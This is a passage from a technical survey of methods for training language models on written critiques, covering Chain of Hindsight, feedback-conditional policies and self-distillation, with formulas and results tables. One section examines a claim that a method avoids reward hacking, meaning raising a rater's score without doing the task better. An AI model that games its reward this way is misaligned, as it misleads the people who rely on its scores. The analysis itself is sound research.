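$$P(y\mid x,s)=\sum_{c\,\to\, s}P(c\mid x,s)\,P(y\mid x,c),$$

where the sum covers all critiques that become the score $s$. A model conditioned on the score therefore learns a mixture of the distributions it would have learned from the critiques. Asked for 0.8, it gives a redundant response some of the time and a misspelt one the rest of the time. A developer who keeps the critiques can ask for either.

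Conditioning on written critiques leaves few examples of each condition. Two labels divide 10,000 responses into groups of thousands, whereas 10,000 written critiques may all be different. The model can learn from them only if it treats critiques with similar meanings alike, which depends on what it learned about words in pretraining.

Luo and colleagues also count on this knowledge to request combinations of qualities that are rare in the data. If correct, efficient and compact programs each make up 20% of a model's attempts, and the three qualities are independent, only 0.8% of attempts have all three. Many more have one or two, and the critiques point these out. Luo and colleagues compare this with image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training on separate captions about bananas and surfers. The analogy is reasonable, but the theory doesn't guarantee that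 such requests will work, because the loss determines the model's behaviour only for feedback that occurs in training.

### Where the critique goes

Researchers have put critiques in three different places in the training text, and the model learns something different from each.

| Training text | Part the loss counts | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, prompt, the response that earned the critique | Response | Which responses earn which critiques |
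| Prompt, earlier attempt, critique of that attempt, better attempt | Better attempt | How to improve on an attempt |
| Prompt, response, critique | Critique | How to judge a response |

The same critique can have opposite effects depending on where it appears in the training text. If "too long" comes before the response it criticises, training makes long responses more likely after those words. If it comes between an earlier attempt and a better one, training makes the next response shorter. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the difference between treating feedback as a goal and treating it as a state, meaning part of the situation in which the model acts.

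Where a critique is placed also determines whether it is useful. "You forgot to carry the 1 in the second line" helps a model revise the calculation, but if it is placed before the response it describes, it teaches the model how to make that mistake, which no user will request. Users nearly always ask for responses that would earn general praise, so conditioning a response on its own critique makes little direct use of the most specific criticism.

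Reviews of the field sometimes confuse training on the response that received the feedback with training on a revised response. ALT, the method of Abadal Lloret and colleagues, does the former. Tayal and colleagues give it as an example of feedback-conditioned training, which they define as learning from a critique and a revised response.

### Chain of Hindsight

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put two responses to the same prompt into one training text. A typical text has a question, the word "Bad" and the weaker answer, then the word "Good" and the stronger answer. Some templates start with the stronger answer, and some use longer phrases such as "a worse summary". The researchers filled in these templates from human ratings rather than collecting written critiques, so the words add little information to the ratings. The new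 element is the comparison, since the model has one answer in its context while it learns to predict the other.

Writing $z$ for the whole text, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i m_i\,\log\pi_\theta(z_i\mid z_{<i}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for tokens in a response and 0 for tokens in the feedback. Liu and colleagues leave out the feedback tokens because training on them makes the model generate worse responses. They are inconsistent about whether both responses count. Their formula includes every response token, but their description of the training averages the loss over the last response only.

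The difference matters because the developer later puts only "Good" after a new question, with no earlier attempt. If the loss covers both responses, the templates that start with the stronger answer prepare the model for this, just as plain conditional training does. If the loss covers only the last response, that response always follows another answer, so the model is never trained to answer without one.

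The two answers in a preference pair are often similar, so the model could reduce its loss by copying from the first answer instead of learning the task. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hid between 0% and 5% of the earlier tokens. At 5%, a 20-token passage has a 36% chance of having no hidden tokens. They also added the ordinary next-token loss on pretraining text to preserve the model's general ability, and did the same for the comparison methods.

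They trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the OPT models on three collections of human comparisons: answers to questions researched on the web, dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and summaries of Reddit posts. Seventy-five hired raters then chose between the two responses in each pair. The table shows the percentage of choices for each side, averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage for summaries and over helpfulness and harmlessness for dialogue.

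| Compared with | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: other | Summaries: tie | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: other | Dialogue: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good responses only | 44.0 | 28.2 | 27.9 | 39.4 | 19.1 | 41.5 |
| Plain conditional training | 42.3 | 29.6 | 28.2 | 36.8 | 22.1 | 41.0 |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 24.0 | 36.9 | 23.4 | 39.8 |

Chain of Hindsight's lead over RLHF, the result that attracted the most attention, depends on how well one research group got PPO to work on models that are now old and small. The comparison with plain conditional training is more informative here, since both methods condition on ratings but only Chain of Hindsight shows the model a second answer. On automatic measures of summary quality, Chain of Hindsight was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for the smallest models and overtook it as the models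 grew.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the wording by training a version with only binary ratings. It still beat RLHF on summaries, by 42.4% to 32.1%. When raters compared it with the version trained on worded feedback, 74.3% of comparisons were ties, 15.1% favoured the worded version and 10.6% favoured the binary one. (The paper's text gives 14.1% and 11.6% for the last two.) Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the model two answers, and the study is only weak evidence for the value of feedback in words.

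### Rewriting the instruction

Another way to put feedback into words is to change the instruction. Hindsight instruction relabelling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the idea of Hindsight Experience Replay to text. When a model asked for a correct answer gives a wrong one, the developer replaces the instruction with a request for a wrong answer, which the response satisfies, and trains the model on the new pair. Liu and colleagues class this as a chain with a single response, and criticise its training as complicated because it adds two losses to the usual one.

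*AgentHER* (2026) uses the same idea for software agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. GPT-4o-mini reads a summary of what a failed agent achieved and writes a new user request that the agent's actions would have fulfilled perfectly. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, then checks each claim in the new request against the record of the agent's actions, because a false claim would teach the agent that a failure counts as success. Even when the relabelling is accurate, the new tasks are whatever failing agents happen to accomplish, which may not be what users want done.

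### Training on the revision

In imitation learning from language feedback, which Scheurer and colleagues developed in 2022 and 2023, a person writes a critique of a model's response, and a language model uses it to revise the response. The developers then fine-tune a model on the best revisions. The critique doesn't appear in the final training text, so the finished model needs no condition.

The method amounts to filtering with a better source of samples. Ordinary filtering draws responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, whereas this method draws them from a model that is also given the earlier attempt $y_0$ and its critique $c_0$. If the reference model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and a critique raises the rate to 40%, the developer gets 40 times as many correct examples from the same number of samples. The method makes good use of specific criticism, provided the model can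 interpret and apply it.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, treat training on successful revisions as a special case of a wider family of methods. They found that this training did worse than methods with a baseline, which also learn from failed revisions. When they applied ordinary reinforcement learning to both attempts together, the model improved at its second attempt, after feedback, but hardly at its first. This is a serious drawback because in many uses nobody will be there to criticise the first attempt.

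### Free-form critiques in ALT

Short worded labels worked well for Abadal Lloret and colleagues, as described earlier, but free-form critiques did not. They had GPT-3.5 write unrestricted comments on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a 6-billion-parameter model to produce each summary from its critique. After six rounds of sampling and training, the summaries had changed noticeably but were no better. Their average reward-model score was 2.82, compared with 2.89 for the starting model's summaries. GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's summaries about half the time (51%), and to a PPO-trained model's only 33% of the time.

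Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect that the rater, GPT-3.5, is at fault, because it contradicted itself about the same summary and was more consistent when it had to choose from a fixed list. Their explanation fits the gain formula, by which conditioning on praise achieves nothing if the praise doesn't depend on the response. They add that small models may struggle to understand long feedback.

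Some researchers have responded by restricting the wording. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026), which concerns control tasks such as moving objects with a gripper, assembles each critique from three stock phrases that give the stage of the task, whether the action was good, and which movement would correct it. The paper argues that such critiques are cheaper and more consistent than free-form ones from people or language models, and vary less in ways that don't matter for control.

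### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues ran the fullest test of written critiques as a condition, and they call their model a feedback-conditional policy. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, and used problems from Big-Math, a collection of 251,000 mathematics problems. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave each response a casual comment in the style of an ordinary user, a more careful assessment in the style of a professional reviewer, and a score from 0 to 10.

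#### Training on a fixed set of critiques

The offline stage, which uses a fixed dataset, has four steps:

1. Sample eight responses to each problem from the base model.
2. Discard the problems on which all eight are right or all eight are wrong, and keep one right and one wrong response to each of the others.
3. Ask GPT-5-nano for a critique of each response.
4. Train the model to predict each response from its critique and the problem, for one pass through the data.

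To use the model, Luo and colleagues drew a critique at random for each new problem from a pool of favourable ones in the training data, and put it before the problem. The model averaged 28.8% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.0% for the base model and 30.4% for filtering. A separate experiment on general reasoning gave the same order, with 43.5% for the conditional model, 38.7% for the base model and 44.6% for filtering.

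They also checked whether the model responds to different requests, using MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Requested critique | Accuracy | Responses containing code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly positive | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Wholly negative | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

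The base model's accuracy on these problems was 63.8%. Luo and colleagues take the wide gap in accuracy between positive and negative requests as a sign that the model can learn from bad examples without repeating their faults when asked for a good response. In the other rows, the request is for a correct answer with one additional feature, and accuracy falls below the base model's in both cases. A plausible explanation is that verbose responses and those with code were more often wrong in the training data, so a request for code also makes other features of wrong responses more likely. This makes it less likely that a model can freely combine qualities it has seen separately.

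#### Retraining under the critique received

The online stage repeats a short cycle. The current model receives a problem with a favourable critique $c^+$ from the pool and writes four responses. GPT-5-nano then writes a fresh critique $c$ of each response, and the model trains on

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c).$$

The condition in this loss is the critique that the response received. The critique that the developer requested plays no further part. This replacement is what allows the model to learn. If the model trained on its own responses under the requested critique, the average gradient of the log-probability would be

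$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c^+)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c^+)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c^+)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Training a model to imitate its own samples under the same condition that produced them gives it no direction in which to improve, because the samples already follow the distribution it would learn.

With the received critique, good and bad responses go to different conditions. Suppose the model, asked for a correct and clear solution, claims that 91 is prime. GPT-5-nano calls the answer clear but wrong, and the model learns to give this answer when asked for something clear but wrong. Only responses that earned the praise remain as examples of it. For a single favourable critique $c^+$, their distribution is proportional to

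$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c^+)\,p(c^+\mid x,y),$$

so each cycle multiplies by the chance of approval once more, as repeated rounds with labels do. If 60% of the responses are right, and the rater praises 90% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones, then right responses make up $0.54/(0.54+0.08)$, or 87%, of the new examples of praised work. An exactly trained model would move from 60% to 87% in one round.

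The new critique rarely repeats the requested one word for word. The model has to treat "accurate and easy to follow" and "correct and clear" as the same kind of praise, or the examples would never affect its output when conditioned on $c^+$.

#### Results

The comparison model was trained with GRPO on GPT-5-nano's 0-to-10 scores. The table gives average accuracy in percent. IFEval, which is outside the training subject, tests whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit.

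| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0 | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 | 38.5 |
| Filtering | 30.4 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
| Filtering, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 | 38.8 |
| Conditional, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 | 38.6 |
| Conditional, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 | 39.0 |

The online stage accounts for nearly all the improvement in mathematics and brings the conditional model level with GRPO. The conditional model's average across the five mathematics benchmarks is 0.3 points higher, but this lead is too small to show that it is better. Two of the benchmarks are yearly editions of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, and solving one more AIME problem in every test run would raise the average by 0.67 points. The conditional model was 5.0 points better than GRPO on the 2024 competition and 5.8 points worse on the 2025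 one.

Settings unrelated to critiques had a larger effect. The 38.7% result comes from a run that collected responses to 2,048 problems at a time and updated the model four times on each collection. With 512 problems and a single update, accuracy was 35.3%. Luo and colleagues used this smaller set-up as the starting point for their other tests. Choosing a new favourable critique for every response, instead of one per problem, reduced accuracy to 34.1%. Drawing the online problems from a different dataset reduced it to 34.3%.

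In the same set-up, user-style comments in both stages gave 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for reviewer-style critiques. That is 5.8 points above the base model, and Luo and colleagues conclude that cheap, informal feedback is useful. However, GPT-5-nano, which simulated the user, was given the correct final answer before it wrote the casual comments, and it wrote the reviewer's assessment in the same reply. Real users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and may be pleased with a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

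#### When critiques praise concision

Some favourable critiques praised the response for being concise. When Luo and colleagues included these among the requests in the online stage, responses became shorter and shorter and the loss became unstable. After they removed every critique that mentioned length from the pool, responses grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

They attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. When asked for a concise answer, the model gives a short one, the rater praises it for being short, and training makes the next answers shorter still. The formula for repeated rounds shows why this need not stop by itself. Suppose response lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, and each additional 100 tokens halves the chance of praise for concision. Multiplying the curve by that chance lowers the mean by 69 tokens and leaves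 the standard deviation unchanged. The rater does not judge concision against a target length, so each round has the same effect, and four exact rounds take the mean from 500 to about 223. In mathematics, where longer reasoning tends to produce better answers, the shortening also reduces accuracy.

#### How far the experiments support the claims

Luo and colleagues describe their method as working without verifiers, conversion to scores, or data filtering. That is true of the loss, which contains no number from the rater, but their experiments relied on all three. They used correctness to discard problems and to choose one right and one wrong response to each of the rest. They used the 0-to-10 scores to decide which critiques were favourable enough for the pool. GPT-5-nano also checked each response against the correct final answer before writing its critique.

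Balancing the responses can change the result considerably on hard problems. Suppose the base model is right 20% of the time, and the rater calls 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones correct. Without balancing, 69% of the responses with a favourable critique are right, compared with 90% when there are equal numbers of right and wrong responses. A rater that knows the answer makes fewer mistakes, which would reduce the benefit, but the experiment then depends on the answer key for rating as well as for balancing. The method remains untested on tasks such as essay writing, which have no answer key, although such tasks are the main reason for wanting to learn from critiques.

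The critiques were also less detailed than one would expect from the argument for using them. The prompt limited GPT-5-nano to adjectives and adverbs in its summary for the reviewer's role, and ruled out any mention of where the response went wrong or how it could improve. The critiques were therefore closer to lists of attributes, such as "correct", "clear" and "verbose", than to a teacher's comments. The experiments show that a model can learn from attributes in varied wording, but not that it benefits from explanations, since the critiques contained none.

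Luo and colleagues also infer that the conditional model avoids reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. Their evidence is that GPT-5-nano gave the conditional model's responses lower scores than GRPO's later in training, while the two methods had similar accuracy. But GRPO optimises those scores directly, so we would expect it to score higher. The scores also cover clarity, completeness and rigour, which accuracy on the final answer doesn't measure, and GRPO's responses may have been better in these respects. To settle the question, independent judges would have to rate the quality of both models' solutions.

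### Training the model to write the critique

A developer can also train the model in reverse, to predict the critique from the response. Critique fine-tuning, which Wang, Yue and Chen introduced in 2025, trains a model this way and then uses it to solve problems. The loss rewards accurate judgement, so any improvement in problem-solving must come from what the model learns about the subject by judging solutions.

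When Luo and colleagues tried critique fine-tuning with GPT-5-nano's brief critiques, accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks fell to 9.1%, about a third of the base model's. They acknowledge that the method can do well with detailed critiques. A model learns some mathematics from a critique that works through an error, but only the verdict from one like "incorrect and incoherent". After training on thousands of such verdicts, the model may have started writing them in place of solutions. The result shows that critique fine-tuning needs better critiques than conditional training does, but it doesn't show that critique fine-tuning is worse when both methods have good critiques.

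Song and colleagues avoid the problem by making critique prediction a side task. Their model learns to solve problems from rewards while also learning to predict the critique of each attempt. Even when a failed attempt earns a reward of 0, the model can learn from every word of its critique. The trained model can also criticise its own first attempt and try again when no other feedback is available. They report better first attempts than with GRPO alone on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

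### Work in 2026

An independent replication of Luo and colleagues' experiments is hard to find. The closest is the work of Cui and colleagues, whose quality labels for pretraining text appeared in the previous section. They also had Qwen3-30B-A3B write a one- or two-sentence critique of each document, which they placed before the document in training. When using the trained model, they gave it critiques of the kind that excellent text in the same field would receive, written by a language model. They report that critiques gave results 2.6 points better on average than the other forms of feedback.

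This is the best evidence so far that longer feedback can be more useful than a label, and it contrasts with the failure of free-form critiques in ALT. One likely reason is that ALT's rater, GPT-3.5, commented on summaries freely and contradicted itself, whereas Qwen3-30B-A3B followed a rubric and scored each document on five qualities as well as writing the critique. But Cui and colleagues added critiques to existing documents, so their result doesn't show what happens when a model learns from critiques of its own responses, the setting in which Luo and colleagues saw most of their gains.

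Other successors reintroduce the reward. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a model writes a draft, a judge supplies both a critique and a reward, and the same model uses the critique to write a second version. The rewards then guide training on both versions. *More Than a Score* (2026), which applies verbal feedback to recommendation systems, describes recent work in general as combining written critiques with scalar rewards. In these methods, the critique helps the model find a better response, and the reward still determines how strongly training reinforces it.

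## Training the model to do without the feedback

A critique of a particular answer can't be written before the answer. A model that takes a critique as input therefore needs a substitute when it is used, and the feedback-conditional policy of the previous section is given a favourable critique from another problem. General praise is easy to reuse this way, but a specific comment such as "line 2 divides by zero for an empty list" depends on the answer it describes.

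The alternative is to use the critique only during training, and to train the model to answer without it as it would with it. Researchers call this self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the predictions of a larger one (the teacher). In self-distillation, the student and the teacher are the same network, but only the teacher's input contains the feedback.

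### The procedure and the loss

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student samples an answer $y$ to a question $x$, with no feedback in its input.
2. The rater returns feedback $f$ on that answer, such as an error message or a written critique.
3. The developer gives the same network the question and the feedback, followed by the answer it has already written, and records its probability for every possible next token at each position. These are the teacher's predictions.
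4. The developer trains the student to bring its own predictions at those positions closer to the teacher's.

The third part generates no text, so the network can process all positions at once. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, by Hübotter and colleagues, gives the loss for one answer as

$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]\Big).$$

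The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the optimiser treat the teacher's predictions as constants. Without it, the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback, which would make the teacher's and student's predictions match without improving the student. As in conditional training, no gradient has to pass through the rater or the sampler.

### A faulty program, token by token

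Suppose the task is to write a function that averages a list, and the model produces this:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

One test uses an empty list, and the program stops with the message "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". The table gives invented probabilities for four tokens of the second line, without and with the error message in the input.

| Token written | Without the message | With the message | Log of the ratio |
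|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| `sum` | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| `/` | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.02 |
| `len` | 0.97 | 0.40 | −0.89 |

When the message is in the context, the best way to start the line is to check for an empty list, so probability moves from `return` to `if`. Once the model has written `return sum(xs) /`, it can still fix the program by dividing by `max(len(xs), 1)`, so probability moves from `len` to `max`. The probabilities of the tokens in between hardly change, because a correct program could contain those tokens too.

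The last column acts as an advantage. Hübotter and colleagues show that a gradient step on the loss is a policy-gradient step in which each possible next token $v$ has the advantage

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

GRPO would give every token of this program the same advantage, including `sum`, which was correct. Self-distillation makes `return` and `len` less likely and barely changes the probabilities of the other tokens. It does this even when every sampled program has failed, in which case GRPO provides no training signal.

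Hübotter and colleagues show the same effect in a real model. They asked Qwen3-8B for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, then gave the feedback "Don't include n." The feedback changed the probabilities at only the few tokens that set the range.

The ratio inside the logarithm has the same form as the ratio that guidance raises to a power $w$ at sampling time. Guidance requires the condition every time the model is used, whereas self-distillation is meant to train the model to reproduce the effect of $w=1$ without it.

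### Which lessons the student can absorb

The student has to make a single prediction for all the feedback that might follow, since it receives none of it. If training minimises the forward KL, as some versions do, the best prediction is the average of the teacher's predictions:

$$\pi^*(v\mid x,y_{<t})=\sum_f P(f\mid x,y_{<t})\,\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t}).$$

The student can learn a lesson from the feedback if that feedback is predictable from the question. For example, functions that average a list nearly always need to handle an empty list, so the teacher's predictions agree and the student can adopt them. But suppose half of the users want metric units, the other half want imperial units, and the question doesn't indicate which. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to the unit each user wants, the student's best prediction is 0.5 for each unit, so it learns nothing useful about which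 to choose.

In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation for mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) take a similar criterion from robotics. Extra information for the teacher is safe if the student can reconstruct it from its own input. In one driving experiment they cite, an agent that knew the exact layout of the scene successfully taught an agent that had only a camera, because the camera image shows the layout too.

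### Learning from error messages

Hübotter and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). They trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using error messages like those on a coding website as feedback. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed only a quarter as many generated programs to match GRPO's final score. The training and test problems appear to be the same, with half of each problem's tests available during training. The comparison with GRPO is still fair, but it is weak evidence about performance on new problems.

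If another attempt at the same problem has passed the tests, SDPO can give the teacher that program as feedback instead of an error message. The table shows how the choice of feedback affected accuracy.

| Feedback in the teacher's input | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| The model's own correct programs | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
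| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The two kinds of feedback complement each other because the published prompt uses the error message only when no attempt has succeeded. Training with error messages alone did no better than GRPO's final 41.2%, although these runs stopped at step 60 and the main comparison continued to step 80. Much of SDPO's lead therefore depends on correct programs identified by the unit tests.

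A separate experiment gives better evidence that the error messages themselves help. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on nine problems it almost never solves, one at a time, starting without a correct program. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the error messages in the input. The teacher's initial accuracy was zero on most of these problems, so its corrections to individual tokens were useful before it could write a correct program.

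SDPO can also work when the rater only marks attempts right or wrong, by using successful attempts as feedback on failed ones. On science questions and tool use, with separate test questions, the paper reports an average of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Most of this lead comes from Olmo3-7B-Instruct on chemistry, one of ten combinations of model and subject, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. Across the other nine, SDPO led by about one point on average, and GRPO scored higher in three.

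Because the teacher and student share weights, errors in one can spread to the other. With no restriction on the teacher, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Freezing the teacher at its original weights gave 48.8%, and letting it change slowly gave about 50%.

### Learning from a rewritten answer

Song and colleagues use the critique to get a new answer instead of re-scoring the old one. The model writes a second attempt $y_1$ with its first attempt and the critique in view, and training makes it more or less likely to give $y_1$ straight away. The update is

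$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-\bar r_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\Big],$$

where $\bar r_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. The more obvious baseline would be the average reward of the second attempts, but that fails when critiques work well. If 95% of second attempts are correct, a group of eight is entirely correct 66% of the time. All eight advantages are then zero, even if the first attempts were mostly wrong. With a first-attempt average of 0.25, each correct second attempt gets an advantage of 0.75.

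An exact policy gradient would also multiply each term by the ratio of $y_1$'s probability without the critique to its probability with it. This weight varies widely for long answers. If each token is 2% less likely without the critique, a 300-token answer has a weight of $0.98^{300}$, about 0.002. Song and colleagues leave the weight out, which biases the gradient but made training more stable in their tests.

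They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from Qwen3-235B. The table gives results for first attempts without feedback. Stories are scored out of 10, and all other results are percentages. The last column shows the variant from the previous section that learns to predict the critique.

| Task | Before | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
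| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts hardly improves the first attempt, except on Binary Matrix.

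Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse, so the content of the critiques mattered, which Luo and colleagues couldn't tell from their experiments. However, the model that wrote the critiques is about 30 times the size of the one that learned from them. Some of the benefit may come from the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems, which GRPO had no access to.

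### Critiques that follow the student's steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, kept the student and the loss fixed and varied what the teacher received. The teacher received either a reference solution or one written by a frozen 32-billion-parameter critic. The critic copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step with a correct one, and finished the solution in the student's style. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 282 difficult mathematics problems. The table gives percentages on 30 further problems, with 12 samples per problem.

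| Training | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one sample correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72 | 26.67 | 76.67 |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 | 86.67 |
| Self-distillation, step-aligned critique | 35.83 | 56.67 | 90.00 |

The step-aligned critique got 129 of 360 samples correct, compared with 71 for GRPO and 110 for the reference solution, so its average accuracy was 16.11 and 5.27 points higher. Kara and Ersoy chose the best checkpoint separately for each figure, using the test problems themselves, which inflates all the scores. The lead over GRPO is large enough to be believable for this model and dataset, but the 19-sample lead over the reference solution could come from two or three problems.

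Their token-level plots suggest a reason for the difference. A reference solution lowered the probability the teacher gave to nearly every token the student wrote, even in a fully correct answer, because it usually takes another route and uses other notation. The step-aligned critique raised the probability of the correct steps and sharply lowered the probability of the tokens after the error. The critique also had to be worded precisely. When the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher's predictions favoured the error, probably because language models tend to repeat passages already in their input. When the critic wrote "This step is correct" without copying the step, the teacher's predictions moved away from correct work.

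The critic had the reference solution, though, and its feedback on a wrong answer ended with a complete corrected solution, so the experiment doesn't compare a critique alone with a solution. Both teachers had the final answer. They differed in how closely their solutions followed the student's own work.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested the effect of critiques on a larger scale. They located the first error in each of hundreds of wrong answers and measured how the teacher's predictions changed just after it, compared with correct passages earlier in the same answer. A useful teacher should change its predictions more after an error (a positive shift) and make the student's tokens there less likely (a negative change). The table gives both measures for Qwen3-1.7B, in standard deviations.

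| Teacher's input | Shift, logic puzzles | Change, logic puzzles | Shift, hard mathematics | Change, hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |

The reference solution gave almost no indication of where the error was. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error takes reasoning, and that a network which only scores a finished answer has no opportunity to reason. Writing a critique provides that opportunity. All the critics had the same reference solution as the teacher, but GPT-5.2 is also a far stronger model, so the last row is the fairer test of the argument. The effect in that row is in the predicted direction but small.

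Each critique quoted the sentence that contained the error and explained why it was wrong. The quote was the main help in locating the error, but the explanation did more to make the student's tokens less likely. With a larger teacher, a quote alone could make those tokens more likely, which fits Kara and Ersoy's observation about copying.

### How much of conditional training is left

SDPO and the methods of Song and colleagues and of Kara and Ersoy all put feedback into the input as text, and none of them needs a derivative from the rater. But they drop the loss that defines conditional training, since they never train the model to predict a response from the feedback it received. The teacher can use feedback only because of what the network learned in earlier training. After self-distillation, there is also no feedback condition to specify in the prompt.

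These methods use reinforcement learning to different extents. SDPO's update is a policy gradient on fresh samples, but the advantages come from the teacher's predictions instead of the reward, so the update may not raise the expected reward. SDPO still uses the reward to decide which attempts can serve as correct examples. Song and colleagues multiply every self-distillation update by a reward minus a baseline and also train both attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning, so their method is reinforcement learning with a better source of samples. Kara and Ersoy use no reward in their loss and rely instead on the critic's comparison with the reference solution.

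### Wrong critiques, weak models and leaked answers

A method without a reward in its loss has no protection against a wrong critique. In one of Kara and Ersoy's examples, the task is to find how many solutions the equation $2x+3y=763$ has. The student answered that there are infinitely many integer solutions, which is true. The reference solution gives 127 because it counts only non-negative solutions, although the question doesn't mention that restriction. The critic marked the student's fourth step wrong for ignoring the restriction, but marked the fifth step, which concludes "infinitely many", correct. Training on this feedback teaches the model to assume a condition that isn't in the question. Song and colleagues' reward would catch a critique that turned a right answer into a wrong one, but not a mistake in the answer key.

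A weak model may be unable to use a correct critique. SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and with Qwen3-0.6B it worked better when Hübotter and colleagues mixed in GRPO's advantage estimates. Small models are also poor critics. Given the reference solution, Qwen3-1.7B quoted a passage near a real error in only about 20% of wrong answers, while GPT-5.2 did so in roughly 60%. Weak critiques may still help. In a short training run on 320 puzzles with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Maniparambil and colleagues recovered most of the benefit of GPT-5.2's critiques by using the model as its own critic.

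Leakage occurs when the feedback contains the answer. If the teacher's input includes "127", it will predict 127 as the final number whatever the preceding reasoning. The student then learns to write 127 after a faulty derivation, which helps only if the same question comes up again. In cruder cases, the model mentions the hidden material. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, measures how often this happens and describes several prompting strategies that bring the rate close to zero. This kind of check can find copied content but not a conclusion that the reasoning doesn't support.

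A teacher that has the answer also has less need to reconsider. Robert and Qader describe how such teachers make words like "wait" and "maybe" less likely, although a student without the answer needs to stop and reconsider. They cite relative drops in accuracy of up to 17% for models already trained to reason at length. In a test they cite on Qwen3-8B, self-distillation raised accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5% as the model lost some of its rarer correct approaches.

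Hübotter and colleagues present the shorter answers as a benefit. SDPO's answers were more accurate than GRPO's and up to 11 times shorter, and the GRPO answer they print uses "Wait" 25 times while making no progress. Both accounts can be right, since the models that lost accuracy had already learned to use such pauses productively. Critiques may also do less damage than solutions. On the logic puzzles, Maniparambil and colleagues examined the tokens where the feedback changed the teacher's predictions most. With a critique, the teacher's most likely next token was a word such as "Wait" or "But" at 23.9% of those positions after an error and 7.7% elsewhere. With a reference solution, it was 4.9% in both cases.

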